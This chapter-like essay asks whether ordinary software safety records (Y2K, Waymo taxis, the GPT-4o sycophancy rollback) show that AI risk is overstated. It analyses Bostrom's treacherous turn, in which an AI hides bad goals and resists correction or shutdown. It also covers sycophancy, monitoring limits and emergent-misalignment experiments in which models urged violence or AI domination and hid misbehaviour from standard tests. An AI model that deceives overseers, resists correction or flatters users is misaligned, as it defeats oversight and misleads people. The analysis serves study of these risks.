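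Organisations responded by checking and rewriting millions of lines of code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an official estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, and the higher figure came from a magazine journalist.

The new year brought hundreds of reported faults, most of them minor. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. A more serious fault affected the ground station of an American intelligence satellite system shortly after the date changed. The committee could not verify every incident on its list or be sure that Y2K had caused each one.

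The fault did lasting harm in Sheffield, England. A hospital computer used the mother's age to estimate the chance that a baby would have Down's syndrome, and after the new year it calculated ages wrongly. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that 150 high-risk women were told they were at low risk. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions.

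Nobody found the error for more than four months, partly because the service's good record had made people slower to notice it. When the results looked odd, staff assumed that a different mix of women was coming for tests. An official inquiry found that the service's earlier success had led to "a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software".

### Repairs or a small threat

After the new year passed mostly quietly, the Senate committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but argues that most of the money was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then corrected them, a policy he calls "fix on failure". He would have made an exception for a few critical systems that had to run without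 a break.

Arthur (2000) turned the disagreement into a parable in *The last word on Y2K*. Before the year 1000, a German town pays rat preventers a great deal of money. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain that they paid to prevent something that never came.

People could not tell whether the Y2K threat had been large just by looking around their own town. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the threat was large or small. If it was small, a quiet new year was certain. If it was large but repairs were thorough, a quiet new year still had, say, a 90% chance. Seeing a quiet new year would then lower the probability that the threat was large only from 50% to about 47%, because a quiet new year was likely in both cases.

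The result is very different for a country that relied on computers as heavily as the United States did but repaired nothing. If the threat was large, that country might have had only a 10% chance of a quiet new year. A quiet new year there would lower the probability that the threat was large to about 9%. The countries that prepared least therefore provide much better evidence about the size of the threat than the United States does.

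### Countries that prepared little

Quiggin's main example is Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs covered only critical systems. The body's head estimated that 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy had no major breakdown. The Senate committee lists failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice, and a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999, but nothing close to a collapse.

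The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Foreign countries may have relied less on computers than Americans assumed. They may have done more repairs in the last two months of 1999, with help from multinational companies and from tools and experience other countries had already developed. Some had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Many had extra staff ready or switched to manual operation.

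Quiggin thinks it absurd to say that Italy had few Y2K problems because it lacked computers. He adds that less advanced countries should have suffered more, because they relied more heavily on old programs. He also questions whether late starters were spared because they learned from other countries. On the usual account of Y2K, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which late starters could hardly have done in a few weeks. And if copying others did work so well, he argues, other countries could have saved money by doing the same.

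His argument is the stronger one, though not by as much as he suggests. Italy did repair some critical systems, the ones whose failure people feared most. If those repairs raised the chance of a quiet new year under a large threat from 10% to 50%, Italy's quiet new year would lower the probability that the threat was large to about 33%, which is still much more informative than the American result.

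Reporting was also poor. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although news services had reported incidents in many of them. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. A failed billing system might go unreported for that reason, but a national power cut would be hard to hide, so the missing reports leave the number of small faults uncertain without casting much doubt on the absence of large ones.

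### Evidence from before the new year

Quiggin also argues that people could have seen by mid-1999 that the fears were overstated. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year by then, and no critical system had failed. One consultancy had predicted that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implies a little less than twice as many afterwards. From this, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of later critical failures was zero, even without more repairs.

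That is too confident, because by the rule of three, seeing no failures is still compatible with an expected number as high as three. On the consultancy's figures, that would allow for five or six critical failures later. Accounting systems also reached the new year early, while a power station's controls might not have. Still, five or six failures would be far from the collapse some people feared.

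Better evidence came from testing the machines. The Senate committee reports that in late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The tests showed, before the date arrived, that one of the gravest fears was badly exaggerated.

Y2K faults in ordinary programs, by contrast, were common, and most were easy to repair. Quiggin quotes an American government report in which more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults before the new year, almost all without the public noticing. This is good support for fix on failure as long as somebody notices the failure, but in Sheffield nobody noticed until a routine audit.

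The committee based its verdict on what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999, while Quiggin relies largely on what people could have known by the middle of 1999. Both may be right, because it can be reasonable to pay for protection against a danger and then stop when tests show that the danger is small. If nothing bad happens, that alone does not show that the fear was foolish or that heavy spending was wise.

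Both also had reason to defend their earlier positions. The committee had urged people to prepare for nearly two years, and Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999. He complains that nobody carried out a serious evaluation afterwards. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official report was only 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs and benefits.

He attributes the overspending mainly to incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who recommended repairs could credit them if nothing went wrong. In SDI, the incentives favoured confidence in the software. Parnas wrote that everyone on his panel stood to profit if the project continued. These motives help explain what people said, but they don't show who was right about the software.

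### Using Y2K as a precedent for AI

Someone who cites Y2K to dismiss fears about AI therefore has to show that the threat was small, and the quiet new year alone doesn't show that. The tests of embedded chips and Italy's experience are much better evidence, and they do show that experts can greatly overestimate a danger from software. Someone who credits the repairs with preventing failures also has to show what would have happened without them.

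Even if Y2K was largely a false alarm, people understood the fault unusually well. They knew when most of the trouble would come and could find the fault by reading the code. Quiggin accepts that, leaving embedded systems aside, a complete repair was possible, though very expensive. Where repairs were incomplete, people could usually correct failures after they happened.

SDI is the closer comparison for an AI system that people could not test realistically or correct in time. It is a poor comparison for an ordinary chat assistant, which developers can test on real requests and replace if it behaves badly.

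## Driverless taxis and the record of learned software

Unlike the designers of a missile shield, the developers of a driverless taxi can test it in the conditions where it will work, and a mistake on the road usually harms a few people at most. These taxis also rely on trained models to make life-and-death decisions without a person checking each one. They are therefore the best evidence that a trained model can build up a safety record as ordinary products do, which would support the likeness premise.

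### Trained parts and written checks

A driverless taxi typically has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Trained models turn the measurements into a list of nearby objects, such as vans and cyclists, with the position and speed of each. Other trained models predict where those objects will go in the next few seconds and propose paths for the car. Engineers use trained models because nobody could write rules for recognising every cyclist.

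Engineers can still write some checks by hand. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 11 metres a second. If it can slow by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 12.5 metres to stop. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any path that leaves less than that distance before an obstacle, and can stop the car if no path is acceptable. Some companies leave much more to training than others.

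Engineers can test such a check as they would test flight-control software, and it will catch a bad plan whatever caused the model to produce it. But the check depends on the trained models' list of objects, so if the list leaves out a pedestrian, a path straight through her will pass the check. Written checks therefore protect people from bad planning much better than from bad perception.

### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

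In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

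Even a very safe car could easily fail this test. At the human rate, about three people would die over 275 million miles. A car that was 80% safer would average 0.6 deaths over that distance, so it would have only about a 55% chance of completing it without a death.

If a driverless car's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, testers need about 11 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of proving that it is safer. If the rate is only 5% lower, they need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove such cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing for them requires fewer miles: 3.9 million instead of 275 million, and 161 million instead of 11 billion. A large taxi fleet can cover that distance in service.

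The calculation also assumes that both the car and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, who had worked on clean runs with Littlewood, makes this point in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But taxi companies keep changing their software and extending service to new streets.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest record of driverless taxi travel. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its taxis' crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The counts below are derived from its published figures.

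| Crashes involving | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, and luck may have kept it low. But even if Waymo's true average over this distance were nine, it would still be about 85% below the human figure.

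The total distance is very close to 275 million miles, but that doesn't mean Waymo has passed Kalra and Paddock's test. Their figure applies only if no one has died over that distance, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Waymo analyzes its own safety record, which is an obvious reason for concern. Its researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, that paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than for human drivers. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

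Outside researchers have also found large reductions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. It found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers generally and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. The insurer Swiss Re did that analysis with Waymo, so it was not fully independent. Still, Waymo would find it hard to hide crashes from the police, other drivers and their insurers.

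### Limits of the comparison

An empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 28% injured somebody, but the share was 44% when the car had people in it. If Waymo's injury crashes increased in the same proportion, there would be about 285 instead of 183, which is still 72% below the human figure. The result for pedestrians is even better, and it hardly depends on who is in the taxi.

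Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, where its advantage over human drivers was smallest. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could produce that pattern. Jang saw no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact, but the data can't rule it out.

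The average human driver is also a low standard. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes, so sober drivers are safer than the average driver Waymo uses for comparison. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data needed to compare its cars with only the sober drivers in the same areas.

The results also depend on driving conditions. The human figures exclude motorways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Even among those cities, its reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo drove more than a third of its miles in the first half of 2026, so its record is probably better evidence about the current software than an older record would be, but weaker evidence about rare faults that take years to appear.

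One company's safety record doesn't show that another company's driverless cars are safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

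### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, and earlier in 2023 it had also published figures showing that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

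Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact, but the software did so because it had misidentified the crash. Ariane 5's guidance units failed in a similar way, when a software error triggered a shutdown rule meant for broken hardware.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise changed its software to keep a car still after such a crash. It later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. RAND's 2016 article *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* had warned that public anger over a crash could stop the whole industry, but Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

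A defender of ordinary methods would consider the Cruise case close to a success. The fault injured one person, a regulator had the power to stop the cars, and the company with the worse record left the market. But the regulator depended on evidence that Cruise controlled. Without video or witnesses, the most important part of the crash might have gone unnoticed.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's software has had specific faults despite its good average safety record. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it issued another recall because its taxis had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that taxis were still doing this after Waymo first tried to fix the problem.

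A taxi that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so this fault barely shows in a crash count, however dangerous it is. People found it because cameras on the buses recorded it. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 were likewise a warning of a software fault that a count of injuries would miss.

Federal investigators are also examining a collision with a child outside a school in Santa Monica. According to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), the taxi was travelling at about 17 miles per hour when it braked, and Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 when it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. A human driver might have done worse. But the average crash rate can't show whether the taxi should have been going more slowly outside a school, which the investigators can examine directly.

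### Trust earned in stages

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor generalize from cases like these, arguing that a system must perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such a system would never reach a position where its mistakes could be catastrophic.

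Driverless cars developed roughly in a cycle. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. They also compare Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla, and argue that poor safety hurt Cruise and Uber commercially. Four companies are a small sample, but Cruise fits the argument well.

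In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, doubts that companies will be so patient. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025, an untested update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

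Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that offensive posts are the kind of low-stakes failure they expect to come first, but that doesn't explain why Grok lost so little trust over them. AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor can start asking a chatbot about patients without anyone deciding that it is ready for medicine, whereas a taxi company needs a permit before it can carry passengers without a driver.

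Extending trust in stages therefore requires someone to control the move from one stage to the next. Regulators do this for driverless taxis, and hospitals may do it for software they buy. Nobody does it reliably for a general assistant, because users can switch from a low-stakes task to a high-stakes one in the middle of a conversation.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Bostrom describes a deeper problem in the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He imagines AI spreading through cars, factories and armies over many years. At first there are accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic. Developers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in isolation. It becomes more cooperative as its capabilities grow, so they release it.

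Suppose this system has a goal that its developers would reject, and it can predict that they would change it or switch it off if they knew. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent this, because a system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything. It would behave well while people were watching and could still correct it, and stop behaving well once they no longer could. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The cars in his story really do get safer without deceiving anyone, and people wrongly apply the lesson to a different kind of system.

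More testing of the same sort would not help. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 89 are trustworthy, ten are clumsy, and one is dangerous but behaves well while people are watching. A long series of tests exposes the ten clumsy ones. The dangerous system is then one of the 90 that pass, or 1.1%, and a thousand more tests would not change that share.

Bostrom also describes a version without deception. If a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may at first have no better method than doing useful work. Much later it might be able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which would achieve the stated goal more completely. This is a direct problem for the paperclip example, because a literal reading of an order and a sensible one can lead to the same behaviour for years, until the system has more options.

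### Deception as an engineering problem

Ordinary software has already passed tests by recognising them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that people had written to detect official emissions tests and limit pollution fully only during them. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to deal with deceptive AI in a similar way. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers have advantages over the system they are testing, since they can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. If they still miss it, they have further defences, such as limits on what the system can access and human control of important decisions.

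Those are good reasons to expect developers to catch many deceptive systems. The cases they have caught show that detection sometimes works, but nobody can count the ones they missed. Developers also need to test a detection method on systems they know to be deceptive, and those may be easier to catch than more capable ones.

AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, partly because they give people time to find something better, but it doubts that AI will stay at that level. It compares the problem to espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that some of its staff are spies. It thinks people may get "exactly one chance" to handle the greatest danger.

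The two sides disagree about how reassuring it is to call deception by AI an engineering problem. Engineers have usually solved problems by failing, studying the failure and trying again, so the label is reassuring only if the first few failures are tolerable. They usually are with present chatbots, but would not be with a system that could both hide its aims and do irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect to face such a system, because they think people who use AI will keep up with AI working alone. Waymo's record doesn't help settle the disagreement, because driving a taxi well requires neither ability.

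### Why driving is easy to judge

A driverless taxi has a narrow task, and its operator can add one city at a time. Its crashes are visible, and in the United States the company must report them. Officials have also spent decades counting human drivers' crashes and estimating how far people drive, so the taxis' crash rate can be compared with the human rate. Few other uses of AI have all these features.

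| Use of AI | Narrow task | Visible harm | Known human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Reading medical scans | Yes | Often, though sometimes years later | Roughly, if doctors read the same scans |
| Choosing posts for a social network | Fairly | Rarely | No close human equivalent |
| General chat assistant | No | Sometimes | For a few tasks |

Software that reads medical scans is the closest to driverless taxis, and a hospital could reasonably build up a safety record for it much as Waymo has for its cars. Social networks are much harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, whereas people can usually trace a crash to a fault in the vehicle. A developer can build a record for a general assistant on particular tasks, but not a single record for everything people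 ask of it. An agent that can run commands on a computer may also act outside its task, as agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Driving is also informative because each failure is small. Injuries are infrequent but keep happening, so Waymo can estimate their rate in a way that nobody could for catastrophes. People can also study each injury and change the software afterwards.

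## The GPT-4o update and prompt injection

After a taxi crash, investigators can usually find out what the software got wrong, and the company can change it. Ordinary software owes much of its safety record to such repairs. At AT&T and CrowdStrike, engineers found the code that had failed, corrected it, and could explain why the same failure would not happen again. The likeness premise holds only if AI failures can be diagnosed and fixed in a comparable way.

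Two faults in language models, the trained models that produce text, are relevant to whether the safety record of ordinary software shows that fears about AI are overstated. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made its chatbot flatter people. The other fault, prompt injection, occurs when a model follows instructions that an outsider has put into the text it processes. Neither fault comes from a single line of code that a programmer could correct.

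### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that someone asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, more seriously, the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

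The fault came from the way OpenAI trains its models. After initial training on a large body of text, the company trains the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that each change looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

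This can happen without a mistake in any one signal. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest reply to a bad business idea scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering reply starts to win once approval counts for more than a third of the total, and nothing in the code marks that threshold as dangerous.

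Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model's answers may come to exploit quirks in the people who judge them, and so look better without being better. Researchers call this general problem sycophancy.

### The tests it passed

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who received the new version liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back each day. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

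OpenAI says some of the specialists who try out each model before release thought this one "felt" slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users, and had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. By either account, experienced people had warned OpenAI, but it gave more weight to favourable numbers from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

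CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap, since none involved a specific value in the 21st field. But OpenAI's A/B test had a further weakness, because the company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to judge the result. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on that test because of this fault.

### The rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It later published a detailed explanation and promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release. Willison (2025) compared this explanation of a fault in a chatbot's personality to a good report on a service outage.

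Someone who trusts ordinary methods can claim much of this as a success. Users reported the fault, and the company reversed the update within days and added the missing test. These steps are standard for software, and they worked without anyone examining the model's weights.

But the restored version was sycophantic too. OpenAI had released it in late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. When Airbus recalled its A320s, airlines could reinstall software they knew was free of the problem, but OpenAI had no fault-free version as capable as the one it wanted to keep.

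The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The reporters rightly do not attribute all of these cases to the update, which lasted only a few days. Their account suggests that several versions shared a problem. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a default model that flattered people less. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So the commercial pressure that had helped cause the fault remained after the fix.

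### Beliefs about bugs

Many people believe that a software fault comes from a mistake in the code, that a programmer can find the mistake by reading the code, and that once fixed, it stays fixed. They also expect a program to do the same thing every time it receives the same input, and they think a company that writes down what it wants can get software that does it. Some people who want the public to take AI more seriously argue that all five beliefs are false of trained models. Some of them go further and say that AI is not really software at all.

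The GPT-4o update supports parts of this argument. Reading the code would not have revealed the fault, because there was no faulty line to correct. But the stronger claim, that nobody can work out why a model misbehaves, does not fit the case. OpenAI's staff examined the components of the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked, which showed them what to change. Their explanation was much less detailed than the one for the AT&T failure, where engineers could trace the fault step by step from one faulty instruction to the blocked calls.

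OpenAI also had a written specification of sorts, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The update broke that rule, and no release test checked for sycophancy. An ordinary software company could make the same mistake. The harder problem is that "do not flatter people" has no exact boundary. A tester can check whether a payslip subtracts the right tax, but has to judge whether praise for a business plan is deserved, and testers may disagree.

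The belief about repeated inputs needs the most correction, because people often overstate how much AI differs from ordinary software in this respect. Chat services usually pick at random among the likely next words, so their replies vary. An engineer can turn off this randomness, and the same weights will then give the same answer to the same input, as long as the computer does the arithmetic in the same order.

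The order of additions matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. If it starts with 1,000 and adds one four at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling, and the resulting tiny difference may change which of two words the model chooses. Engineers can keep the order constant, but the model then runs more slowly. Unrepeatable answers therefore result from how companies run their models and are avoidable.

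People who argue that AI is software point out that a computer runs a model by executing code on data, as it does with any other program. Ordinary programs can also produce random results, include code that no person wrote, and contain bugs that nobody manages to find or fix. These points are true and are a good reason to keep the word "software". The other side can reply that calling a model software may not be the best way to explain its behavior, just as chemistry is seldom the best way to explain why a person missed a meeting, even though people are made of chemicals.

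Neither argument shows whether the likeness premise is true, because AI could be software and the premise could still be false. The most important belief here is that a repaired fault stays repaired, which experiments on language models have tested more directly than the GPT-4o update did.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger fault when they trained GPT-4o further on a narrow task. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 6,000 artificial coding tasks with answers that contained security weaknesses. As intended, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. But the retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers recommended violence, and others suggested that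 AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on two comparison sets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set produced broad misalignment on the usual questions. Since the second set contained the same insecure code that had caused misalignment before, the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because an assistant that supplies insecure code without warning may well have bad intentions, while one that supplies it to a teacher who wants it need not.

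The 20% figure needs some caution because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, it comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the experiment twice on each of 12 openly available models, comparing a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both very large, showed the effect both times.

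Other kinds of training data seem to cause emergent misalignment more easily. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. All four then gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. The effect is real but depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions.

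In ordinary software, too, a change in one place can cause a failure somewhere else. An engineer who changes a tax table may break a report that reads it, but the engineer can trace that connection in the code. No line of GPT-4o's code connects insecure programs with opinions about enslaving people. The connection is somewhere in the weights, and researchers had to run experiments to find it.

### Tracing the cause

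In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. Each feature is a pattern of activity, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text.

1. They gave the model the same questions before and after the harmful training, and measured how much each feature's activity had changed.
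2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these features in the original model, to see whether it would start to misbehave.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and weakened them in the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour would stop.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models.

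This suggests that the extra training strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than an honest assistant to hand over bad code, so when the extra training rewards bad code, strengthening the villain is an easy way to reduce the error. This also strengthens the villain's other habits. Some models that write out their reasoning before answering occasionally mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona, which also supports this explanation.

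The result counts against the claim that nobody can find the source of a fault in a trained model. Wang and colleagues could make the fault appear and disappear by changing one feature, much as AT&T's engineers reproduced their failure in a laboratory. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the usual questions still revealed no misalignment.

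But the researchers acknowledge that they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. A company looking for an unknown fault after months of training would have none of these advantages.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models, though their search was less reliable. They picked about 30 likely features per model, and only a fifth of these caused misalignment when strengthened. A feature's rise during the harmful training did not predict how strongly it would affect behaviour. But strengthening the most effective one produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than the harmful training itself ever had.

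To trace the features to their source, they then searched a million web documents for passages that activated them, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on those passages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Models did become misaligned when trained on questions and answers that a language model had made from the same material. The researchers had therefore found text that resembled the misalignment, but could not show that the text had caused it.

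### Repairing the model

Reversing emergent misalignment took surprisingly little data. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous reply. Training on the same amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not quite return to their original level. The researchers also warned against assuming that other forms of misalignment would be as easy to correct.

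Developers may be able to avoid the fault by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained and found that it usually learned the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early could give a model that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not measurably worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. These models may still have had the fault to a small degree, because small differences can be hard to detect.

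Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the usual questions almost disappeared. But when the researchers asked the same questions in a format that resembled the coding tasks, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. A tester who asked 100 questions in that format would have about a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned answers (0.9959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66). A tester who never thought to use the format would be even less likely to find the problem.

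The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. In one mixture, a fifth of the examples contained insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on it gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time in the format that resembled the coding tasks. A later model, GPT-4.1, behaved well on the usual questions after training on the harmless-looking teaching set, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the wording resembled the teaching requests. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

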